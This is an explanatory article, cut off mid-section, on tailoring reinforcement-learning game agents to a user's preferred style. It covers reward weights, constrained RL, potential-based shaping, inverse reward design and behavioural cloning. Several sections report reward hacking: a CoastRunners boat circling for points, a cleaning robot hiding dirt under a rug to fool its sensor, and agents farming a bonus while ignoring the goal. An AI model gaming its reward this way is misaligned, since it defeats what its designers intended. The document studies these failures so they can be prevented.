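# Tailoring Reinforcement-Learning Game Agents to a User's Preferences

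## Rewards, policies and what it means to tailor a game agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. In a video game, the program, known as the agent, controls a character, a car or a hockey player. It plays without being told which button to press, gets a number after each step, and over a very large number of steps shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. Agents trained this way can play very well. The racing agent GT Sophy outraced top human competitors, and *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) measured its own agent against it.

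Tailoring a game agent means getting it to play the way a particular person wants. Users often want something other than strong play, such as a driver that leaves rivals room or a fighter that uses a spear and never a bow. Most of the difficulty is in turning that preference into something a training program can use.

### The learning loop

In a small example game, a character has to reach a trophy on the far side of a wall. At every step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation that here consists of the positions of the character, the wall and the trophy. It picks an action, such as moving one step left or standing still. The game then moves to a new state, and a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward. In this example, the reward is −1 for every ordinary step and +10 for the step onto the trophy, which ends the game.

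The agent's learned rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. A recorded stretch of play, as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory, and a short piece of one is a segment or clip. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards over a trajectory with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward matters, and the closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards influence the agent's choices. Most algorithms also learn to estimate the expected return from each state, and use that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual.

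With γ = 0.9, the agent can take two routes to the trophy. The shorter one takes four steps, brushing along the wall for the first three, and its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. The other crosses open floor in six steps and returns 1.81. A well-trained agent will therefore scrape along the wall, because the reward function rewards speed and has no term for walls.

### Task and style

A style is how the user wants the agent to achieve its task. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) compares a style to an adverb modifying a verb, since the agent still races or fights but does so carefully or aggressively. The paper writes the reward as the sum of a task reward and a style reward.

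That sum goes against the standard advice in the field's main textbook, which is that a reward should communicate "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved." The reasoning is sound, within limits. A chess agent that earns reward for capturing pieces may find ways to capture pieces and lose the game, so its designer should reward only the win and put any knowledge of good play elsewhere, such as in the initial policy.

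A user with a style preference can't follow this, because how the agent plays is part of the goal. Both routes reach the trophy, but the user cares which one the agent takes. Starting the agent with a policy that keeps to open floor would not help for long either, since training would favour the wall once the agent found that it was quicker. Unless the agent copies a person's play, the reward has to include the preference in some form.

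Once it does, behaviour can change a great deal. In *RIDGE*, Mohammed Shifan, Chua and colleagues (2026) wrote separate reward functions for four ways of playing the survival game Crafter: Explorer, Survivor, Craftsman and Warrior. The Craftsman agents made a wooden pickaxe in 70% of episodes and a wooden sword in 16%, while the Warrior agents made them in 12% and 79%. Both tools require a crafting table, which the two groups built about equally often, so the difference comes from what each function rewarded after that. Each reward function had only three training runs, but the gap is large.

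### Who the user is

People who play alongside an agent may not care much about its score. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had participants chase moving targets for a shared team score, each time with one of five agents. One agent ignored its human partner and went after points as if playing alone. It scored more than the other four, and when targets were scarce its teams also had the best totals. Yet participants chose it in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. An even split of points between human and agent predicted their choices, but the scores did not. The agents followed hand-written rules in a very simple game, so the experiment gives evidence of what players want but little guidance on how to train an agent to provide it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences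 Toward AI Teammates*, report a related result from 241 people playing the cooperative card game Hanabi. The final score predicted their preferences less well than other measures, such as the diversity of the agent's actions. Some players want an agent to play for them more than with them. Capobianco and colleagues also consider this use, in which an agent could take over when a game becomes too difficult.

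Game designers are responsible for the player's experience. *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020) reports interviews with 17 people who built game agents at large studios, independent studios and research labs. Seven stressed control over the agent's behaviour. The interviewees also wanted behaviour that players could read. For example, an enemy that is meant to die has to give the player a chance to anticipate its moves. Two engineers found it harder to build a good opponent for a novice than for an expert, which is a problem for a method that maximises performance. One designer's most important test was "Is it fun?" In *Design-Driven Requirements for Computationally Co-Creative Game AI Design Tools* (2021), another designer asked for a way to lock a behaviour once it was right, so that it would stay predictable to players.

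Testers want different things from an agent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists progress through the game, coverage of its possible states, discovery of anomalies and representative behaviour among the aims of automated playtesting. A single best policy serves few of these aims. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at the publisher Electronic Arts trained attackers against the computer-controlled goalie in the ice hockey game NHL 26 to find shots that beat it too reliably. Twenty separate runs of ordinary reinforcement learning produced only two kinds of goal, nine of one and eleven of the other. Repeats are of little use to a tester, so the team withheld reward for goals that resembled earlier finds. A goal counted as similar if it came from the same type of shot, taken within two metres of the earlier one.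 Testers can adjust these criteria without expertise in reinforcement learning.

### The wall example

Designers' complaints about control led some of the same researchers to a proposal, *Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021). It argued that the field paid too little attention to how agents reach their goals and to how training fits the way studios work. The people who decide how a character should move often don't write its code, and on this view it is unrealistic to expect them to learn enough reinforcement learning to edit a reward function. Even an expert would struggle to write a formula for "stealthy" or "boisterous", though most people would recognise either on sight.

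Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an article on the same project, illustrates the problem with a task in which an agent has to get round two walls to a goal. When rewarded only for getting there quickly, the agent took the shortest path and dragged along the walls, which looks wrong for a character that should move like a person. A penalty for being close to a wall can correct this, but when the penalty was too heavy, the agent swung out much too far. A better balance between the speed reward and the wall penalty produced the path the researchers wanted, roughly down the middle.

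The trophy game shows why that balance takes so much searching. Suppose the agent also earns a bonus, s, for every step the character spends away from the wall. The short route earns it only on the last step, and the roomy route earns it on all six. If s is below about 0.70, the short route along the wall still has the higher return. If s is above about 2.22, the best policy is to stand in the open for ever and collect the bonus, because reaching the trophy would end the game. The agent crosses the open floor and finishes only if s is between those values. Microsoft Research's agent did something similar under one badly set combination of rewards, going to the point farthest from the walls and ignoring the goal. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want.

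The researchers' alternative was to let the designer choose by eye:

1. An engineer trains the agent on the task alone.
2. The designer watches pairs of short clips and picks the one closer to the desired style.
3. A neural network learns from these choices to score how much of the style a state shows.
4. Training continues on the task reward plus this learned style reward, and the designer compares new clips.

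Fifty comparisons were enough in the navigation task. Starting from a competent agent also saves computing time and lets a studio try several styles on one base agent. However, the evidence is thin. The researchers acted as the designer themselves and had not yet run a user study. They also measured style by the average distance to the nearest wall, although they had complained that distance from the walls did not fully capture the movement they wanted.

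A learned style reward still needs a weight. The first attempt set it too high, and the agent failed at the task. The next attempt used potential-based reward shaping, which subtracts the previous step's style reward from the current step's total, so that an agent can't gain reward by leaving a good state and coming back to it. This technique guarantees that the best policy for the task remains the best after the style reward is added. That seems to conflict with the aim of tailoring the agent, since an agent trained all the way to that policy should go back to the wall. Presumably the style survives because training stops earlier.

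Their other method seems more useful to a designer, who sets a minimum level of task performance, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds. A scheduler raises the weight on style while the agent does better than the minimum and lowers it as performance slips. The agent started with a task reward of 150, and the researchers tried minimums between 150 and 110. The lower the minimum, the farther the agent kept from the walls. At 150 it didn't move away from them, because any loss of task reward would have put it below the minimum. The designer still has to trade task performance for style, but can now express that trade as a time limit. These tests used a simple two-dimensional prototype. By 2026, Capobianco and colleagues had agents in commercial games that change style on request during play.

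### The steps of the job

Tailoring an agent is a loop of deciding what is wanted, choosing how to communicate it, training the agent, inspecting the result and revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes much the same cycle for rewards and calls the trial and error laborious and error-prone, even for experts.

The first step is rarely finished before the others begin. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that should win races "while maintaining good sportsmanship", which most people would recognise but few could quantify. They add that users refine their idea of a good agent by watching what it does. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that a true reward function might not exist where the judgement is subjective or aesthetic.

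Training time limits how often a user can repeat the loop. GT Sophy takes about ten days to train from scratch on one data-centre graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so a user who had to start again after every change of mind would get few attempts. When inspecting a policy, the user has to judge task and style separately. The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gave each policy one score for completion, which measured whether it did the task, and another for naturalness, which measured whether it did the task in the way the rater expected.

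Most of the methods differ in how the user communicates the preference. Preference elicitation means finding out what a user wants by asking for comparisons, labels, ratings, examples or descriptions. A reward model is a reward function learned from the answers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines several of the feedback channels below, and the others come from different lines of work.

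- Written reward: the user expresses the preference as a formula over quantities in the game, such as speed or distance, and sets the weights.
- Demonstration: the user supplies a recording of someone playing in the way the agent should learn.
- Correction: the user takes a flawed stretch of play and provides a better version.
- Comparison: the user watches two clips and picks the better one.
- Rating: the user gives a single clip a score, for instance from 1 to 10.
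- Live feedback: the user watches the agent play and signals approval or disapproval as it goes.
- Concepts and descriptions: the user names a feature or trait of play and indicates how desirable it is.
- Instructions: the user describes the behaviour in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a reward function.
- Selectable styles: the user picks from styles that a developer has already trained into the agent, or adjusts their strength.

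## Writing the reward by hand, and why it misses what the user wants

The most direct way to give a training program a preference is to write it as a formula. The designer chooses features, which are quantities the game can report, such as speed, race position or contact with another car, and gives each feature a weight. The reward for a step is the weighted sum

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a feature and each w is its weight. The designer trains an agent on this function, watches it play, changes a weight or adds a feature, and trains again.

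Nearly everyone who writes rewards by hand does so by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked the researchers behind published driving agents how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that explained their process described some form of trial and error. *RDA* (2026), which uses an AI model to design rewards, describes manual design as slow and brittle.

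Every round of adjustment takes a training run, and a disappointing result is hard to interpret. Roy, Girgis and colleagues point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that current algorithms may fail to find the best policy, so a correct reward function can still produce a bad agent. The designer then has to guess whether to change the reward or the training.

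Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more orderly procedure. The designer lists the objectives of the task and asks why each one matters, until the answers reach things that matter in themselves. In their driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time. The designer then finds something measurable for each objective, drops measurements that duplicate one another, and sets the weights by asking someone to choose between imagined outcomes. In a racing game, the designer might ask whether the user prefers gaining three places with one contact or one place with none. If each place gained adds 1 to the reward and each contact subtracts L, choosing the clean race means L is greater than 2. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number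 of features.

The procedure has two weaknesses for a user with a style preference. It treats every answer as exact, so one careless choice can permanently exclude the right weights. Asking "why" also tends to turn a preference about how the agent acts into one about results. For example, "Don't dive down the inside" becomes "avoid collisions" unless the user insists that the driving style matters for its own sake, in which case Shi and Knox would keep it as an objective. Their paper covers only the process and its theory, so it doesn't show how well real users would manage.

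### One penalty in a race

An invented racing game shows what a weight does. The agent earns +1 for each pass and loses L for contact with the rival. Suppose that every attempt gets the car past, cleanly or not, and that staying behind earns nothing. If the chance of contact is p, the expected reward for an attempt is

1 − pL

The expected reward for attempting a pass is above zero whenever the chance of contact, p, is below 1/L. With L = 0.5, the threshold is 2, and since no probability exceeds 1, the agent attempts every pass, including those certain to end in contact. With L = 2, it attempts a pass only when the chance of contact is below 50%, and with L = 10, only when it is below 10%.

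Suppose the user wants the agent to race hard but cleanly, and to take more risk on the last lap. The user might accept a 10% chance of contact on ordinary laps, which requires L = 10, and 40% on the last, which requires L = 2.5. But a single value of L sets the same threshold for every lap. With L = 10 the agent is too timid on the last lap, with L = 2.5 it is too rough on the earlier ones, and with a value in between it has both problems.

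If the state includes the lap number, the designer can add a feature that marks the last lap and give it a separate penalty. That fixes one clause of the request, but not "cleanly". The reward still penalizes a light brush as much as a heavy crash, and it doesn't penalize forcing the rival off the track without touching it. Each of these needs another feature and another weight, and the user may not think of them until they see the agent do something objectionable.

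Knox and colleagues give a general version of this calculation. The designer picks three trajectories: a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails. If p is now the probability of success, and G is the return of a trajectory, the reward function rates the gamble and the default equally when

G(default) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(failure)

Solving for p gives the risk that the reward function allows, which the designer can compare with the risk a person would accept. In the racing game, the returns are 0, 1 and 1 − L, so the allowed chance of failure is again 1/L.

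Knox and colleagues applied the test to the nine published self-driving reward functions they could evaluate. Seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashed halfway than to leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is not a fair standard. The designers presumably didn't want such cars. They had chosen weights that made training work, and nobody had calculated what those weights implied.

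A reason to keep the penalty L low is that a beginner agent touches the rival in most of its attempts. A large L would teach it to stay behind, and it would get no practice at passing cleanly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. This keeps the user's tolerance for risk separate from what helps the agent learn.

### Missing features and badly balanced weights

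An outcome that no feature measures has no direct effect on the reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that includes progress towards the destination but omits the passengers' comfort. An agent trained on it can learn to accelerate and brake harshly. Features can also overlap. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice, and the designer may not notice that the damage carries more weight than intended.

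Even with the right features, the weights get harder to find as their number grows. Roy and colleagues, working at the game publisher Ubisoft, measured this in a navigation task. The agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three further requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They gave each requirement a penalty weight and tried seven values for each, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

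| Requirements | Training runs | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also navigated well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and navigated well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and navigated well |

The marker requirement was easy to meet because looking at the marker hardly interfered with reaching the goal. The lava was often in the way, so a low penalty produced agents that walked through it and a high one produced agents that neglected the goal. A finer grid or longer training might have produced a good combination for three requirements, but a designer who has to pay for each run would probably have stopped well before the 343rd run.

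### Judging single steps when the agent adds them up

Booth and colleagues studied how experts write reward functions by hand, using a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

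The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination:

- hungry and thirsty
- hungry but not thirsty
- not hungry but thirsty
- neither hungry nor thirsty

Setting them to 0, 0, 1 and 1 expresses the goal exactly. This reward is sparse, meaning the agent gets nothing until it eats. A dense reward gives feedback on most steps, for instance by rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst.

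Thirty experts from four US research universities each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. Most were graduate students, and all had either worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They thought aloud as they worked, and the ten with the best agents would receive a bonus. Although all the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, 97% of the participants added guidance of their own. Experts apparently choose dense rewards by habit. In the Lunar Lander study of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which tests a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, 10 of the 11 participants also chose dense rewards.

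The additions often changed the task, even though the game has only one goal and four numbers to set. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and compared its results with those of the best policy for the real goal. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of the experts had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

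The usual cause was the seemingly natural approach of ranking the four conditions from worst to best and assigning numbers to match, which 83% of the experts did in their commentary. One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty best (1), followed by being only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35), and both (−1). Under that reward function, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

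A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking there without becoming thirsty. If it succeeds, it can eat for around ten steps at +1 each before thirst returns, and then it has to walk nine steps back at about −1 each. Staying at the water earns 0.3 on most steps. The participant had ranked the conditions, but the agent maximises total reward, so a small reward it can collect on every step may add up to more than a large one it has to travel for. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards accumulate.

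The study's other main finding was that experts often overfit, tuning a reward function so closely to one algorithm or its settings that it worked badly with others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function that each expert had tried, using three standard algorithms. By their fairly broad definition, an expert had overfitted if an earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice under at least one of the three. This was true of 15 of the 22 experts (68%) who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Under one algorithm, a function that one participant dropped led to 138,092 total steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while the function chosen instead led to 1,031.

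A larger computer experiment supports the finding. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did at the real goal, then changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. Changing the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 turned one of the worst functions into a good one. Weights that suit one agent may therefore fail with another, and a studio that updates its training software may have to tune them again.

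Hungry Thirsty is a single, very simple game, and Booth and colleagues could check the rewards only because the real goal was easy to write down. A user who wants "clean racing" can't check a reward this way, so errors would probably be at least as common there and harder to notice.

### Reward hacking

A reward can look reasonable and still give a much higher score to behaviour its designer didn't intend. In the best-known case, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire,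 hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a guiding reward that had changed the best policy. They were meant to lead the boat round the course, but circling among them earned more points than following them.

The invented racing game has a similar flaw. Each pass earns +1 and losing a place subtracts nothing, so the agent can keep earning reward by repeatedly letting the rival through and overtaking it. Subtracting 1 for each place lost removes this incentive.

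That kind of patch is easy once the designer has seen the exploit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this in a game where a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that registers both as clean. When trained on the sensor alone, the agent covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt in hand, and mixed demonstrations of honest cleaning into the training. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei reports that it still incurred one penalty, which must have been for undelivered dirt. The experiment used one fixed layout, and the designer knew both exploits in advance. No designer has a full list of exploits for a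 commercial game with thousands of interacting rules.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a written reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a written reward that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Useful unhackable pairs of rewards exist when the set of policies is limited. So a designer can't rule out reward hacking by writing a formula that is nearly right, though an agent may never come across the policies where the difference matters.

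### Situations the designer did not think of

A reward function can work perfectly wherever the designer tests it and fail elsewhere. In Hungry Thirsty, many reward functions worked when the food was close to the water but failed when it was farther away. The goal was the same, but the designers hadn't considered how the longer walk would change the balance between the four reward values.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The test maps contain only dirt and grass, so the designer never sets a value for lava. When the robot meets lava, the reward formula still produces a number, but that number is unrelated to what the designer wants, and the robot may drive straight in. A game agent might face the same problem on a wet track, with a new weapon or in a level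 that another team built later.

### Guiding the agent without changing the best policy

Potential-based shaping, which the researchers behind the wall task tried, lets a designer add hints without creating exploits like the one in CoastRunners. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

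F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and gives back the gain when it leaves. Added up over a trajectory of T steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

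Because of this guarantee, shaping can't express a style, as the wall task suggested. In the trophy game, the short route along the wall returned 4.58 and the roomy one 1.81. If the designer gives high potentials to states away from the wall, and the starting state has a potential of 2, the returns become 2.58 and −0.19. The wall route still returns 2.77 more, as it would with any choice of potentials.

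Ng, Harada and Russell, who introduced the method in 1999, also proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the game. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.) A user with a style preference wants the best policy to change, so the style reward must be of a kind that isn't guaranteed to preserve it.

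Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, helps explain how an agent can still show a style for a while. Many algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the initial Q-values and leaving the reward unchanged. A style potential therefore works like a first guess that the agent corrects with experience. This fits the suspicion that the shaped agents in Microsoft Research's wall task kept their style because training ended early. However, the proof covers algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, and neural networks may behave differently.

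Shaping is more useful for separating the statement of the problem from the hints that help an agent learn. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn it. A designer could put the task and the style into the first definition and supply hints as potentials, which can't distort either. The gain in speed may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot, which learned only marginally faster than with ordinary hints. But the shaped rewards were much less sensitive to scaling, so the designer had fewer weights to get exactly right.

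### Setting limits in place of weights

Users often find it easier to say how much of something they will accept than how many points it should cost. Roy and colleagues built a method on this idea, using constrained reinforcement learning. The agent maximises its main reward subject to limits:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for each requirement k

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected return on the task, J_k is how often it shows behaviour k, and d_k is the highest rate the designer allows. For each behaviour, the designer writes a test that gives 1 on steps where the behaviour occurs and 0 on steps where it doesn't. The average of these values is the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the limit is a percentage. For wanted behaviour, the designer reverses the test, so "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "fail to look at it at most 10% of the time".

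The training program still uses weights, but it sets them itself. Each requirement has a weight λ_k, called a multiplier, and the agent learns from the task reward minus the weighted violations:

R(s, a) − Σ λ_k C_k(s, a)

where C_k is the test for behaviour k. As training goes on, the program measures the agent's behaviour and adjusts each multiplier:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(J_k − d_k))

The number η sets how fast the multipliers change. If the user of the racing game allows contact on 1% of steps, the agent makes contact on 4%, and η is 10, the penalty for contact rises by 0.3. If the rate later falls to 0.5%, the penalty drops by 0.05, which leaves the agent freer to race. The scheduler in *Acting with Style* worked the same way, but put the limit on the task.

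Roy and colleagues had to solve one problem, among others, to make this work with several requirements. If the agent takes a long time to learn to meet a limit, the multiplier keeps growing until it ruins the training. They demonstrated this by imposing an impossible requirement, that the agent never touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million steps. They fixed the problem by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the task always add up to 1.

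With five limits at once, the agent met them all through trivial behavior but never reached its goal, because any attempt to improve at the task would have broken a limit along the way. The researchers therefore also required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short of that, the multiplier for success also increased the ordinary task reward. The agent then learned to reach the goal within all five limits. The method also worked with four limits on a larger map with uneven terrain, buildings and jump pads, though training took up to 50 million steps.

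This is a clear improvement on the grid search, which found nothing in 343 attempts. The comparison isn't quite even, because runs in the grid search lasted 3 million steps and those with five limits lasted 10 million. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a later paper on robots, takes the idea further by setting the main reward to zero and specifying the whole task through constraints, which leaves no weights to tune by hand.

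Limits suit the racing user quite well. One limit can cover contact on ordinary laps and a looser one contact on the last lap, both as numbers the user can understand. But someone still has to write the tests that detect violations. Although it is easy to test for contact with another car, "driving aggressively" is about as hard to define as it was before. A limit on an average also doesn't control when violations happen. An agent that may touch rivals on 1% of steps could drive cleanly for most of the race and use all of its permitted contact to ram one car.

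### Treating the written reward as evidence

The methods above take the designer's formula or limits as final. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, written with only certain situations in mind. They called the problem of inferring the designer's intended goal from that evidence inverse reward design.

They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations where they test them. In symbols, if w* stands for the weights the designer really wants and w̃ for the weights the designer wrote, then

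P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)])

The trajectories ξ come from an agent that follows the written reward in the test situations, and φ(ξ) counts the features in each trajectory. The expectation E measures how good that behaviour is by the designer's true standard, and β measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, conditional on the written reward.

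In the robot example, the test maps contained no lava, so every possible weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, and the calculation leaves its weight undetermined. To plan cautiously, the agent samples plausible weights and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across them. Some of those weights penalise lava heavily, so the agent goes around it.

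In simulated maps with 5% lava, agents that took the reward literally entered the lava far more often than agents that used inverse reward design. The method also helped when the agent had no feature for lava and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both kinds of agent did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal agents did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. Inverse reward design did worse because its inferences were based on behaviour planned from the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

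This caution is a drawback in games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent avoids everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. A racing agent tuned on dry tracks might drive slowly around a wet one, which is safe but no fun to race against. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features, and it requires solving a planning problem many times. The experiments used a simulated designer, so they don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

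He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same uncertainty to help the designer find mistakes before release:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a few situations.
2. The program works out which other rewards would fit those situations about as well.
3. It searches a large set of new situations for the one where the designer's response would narrow down these possibilities the most.
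4. The designer sees how the agent behaves there and revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

The test used a simple driving simulator in which a car had to merge into the left lane, with a reward made of six weighted features. Simulated designers produced better rewards when the method chose which situations to show them than when they saw random situations or the ones with the most obstacles and traffic nearby. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

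Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then used the system. The rewards they wrote with it led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in new situations than the rewards they wrote with the other two ways of choosing situations. The search also found near misses that the experts rated as bad driving, though they broke none of the researchers' seven scoring rules. This matters for style because users can often recognise a fault that no rule describes.

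A game studio already has a simulator that can keep producing new situations, which is what the method needs most. Computing time is the greater obstacle. The program has to work out the agent's behaviour for every plausible reward in every candidate situation, so 100 rewards and 100 situations would mean 10,000 planning problems per round. He and Dragan could do this because their car planned its path directly from the reward. They describe the simplest way of using reinforcement learning for this step as intractable, and it would be infeasible for an agent like GT Sophy, whose training runs take ten days.

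## Showing the agent how to play

A user who can't write a formula for clean racing may still be able to record a demonstration of it. A training program can then copy the user's actions, or it can look for a reward function that would explain them and train an agent on that function.

### Copying the player's actions

Copying is the simpler method, and its usual name is behavioural cloning. It has three steps:

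1. The user plays while a program records the situation and the player's action, often several times a second.
2. A neural network learns to predict the action from the situation. When a prediction differs from what the player did, training adjusts the network to bring it closer.
3. The network plays. It receives the current situation and predicts what the player would do, and the game carries out the prediction.

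The user doesn't have to choose features or weights, and the agent learns without trial and error. But the agent trains only on situations from the player's own game, while the situations it meets during play depend on its own earlier actions. If it turns slightly late, the car ends up nearer the edge of the track than the player ever drove. The network has no examples from there, so its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the car drifts farther out. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, calls this mismatch covariate shift and describes how small errors compound until the agent's play no longer resembles the player's.

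*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how mistakes add up when an agent imitates a player. Let ε be the chance that the agent makes a mistake, meaning that its action differs from the player's, in the situations the player met. In the worst case, the number of bad steps in a game of T steps grows with εT², because one mistake can make every later step bad. If each mistake affected only one step, the number would be about εT. For example, if ε is 0.1% and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it averages about 5 bad steps in a game of 100 steps and about 19, nearly four times as many, in a game of 200.

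More recordings don't always help. Ross and colleagues cloned a human player's steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The cloned driver kept falling off, and training on more laps made no difference because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the clone copied a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of how to get away.

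Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The agent plays, the expert gives the right action for each situation the agent got into, and the network retrains on the old and new examples together. With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The number of mistakes now grows in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the agent's errors. That condition matters because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, questioning the expert gives no advantage over plain cloning.

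DAgger is also harder for the user, who has to supply the correct steering for a car they aren't driving. Larger networks haven't eliminated the underlying problem. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to agents built on language models to address the same quadratic growth in errors.

### Inferring a reward from the recordings

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the recordings as evidence of what the player was trying to achieve. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The program looks for a reward function under which the player's actions were the best available, then trains an agent on that function with ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward function also applies to situations the player never met, so an agent can use it to practise on a new track, whereas a cloned agent depends on the new track resembling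 the old one.

A reward function R fits the recordings if, for every recorded state s and every possible action a,

Q_R(s, player's action) ≥ Q_R(s, a)

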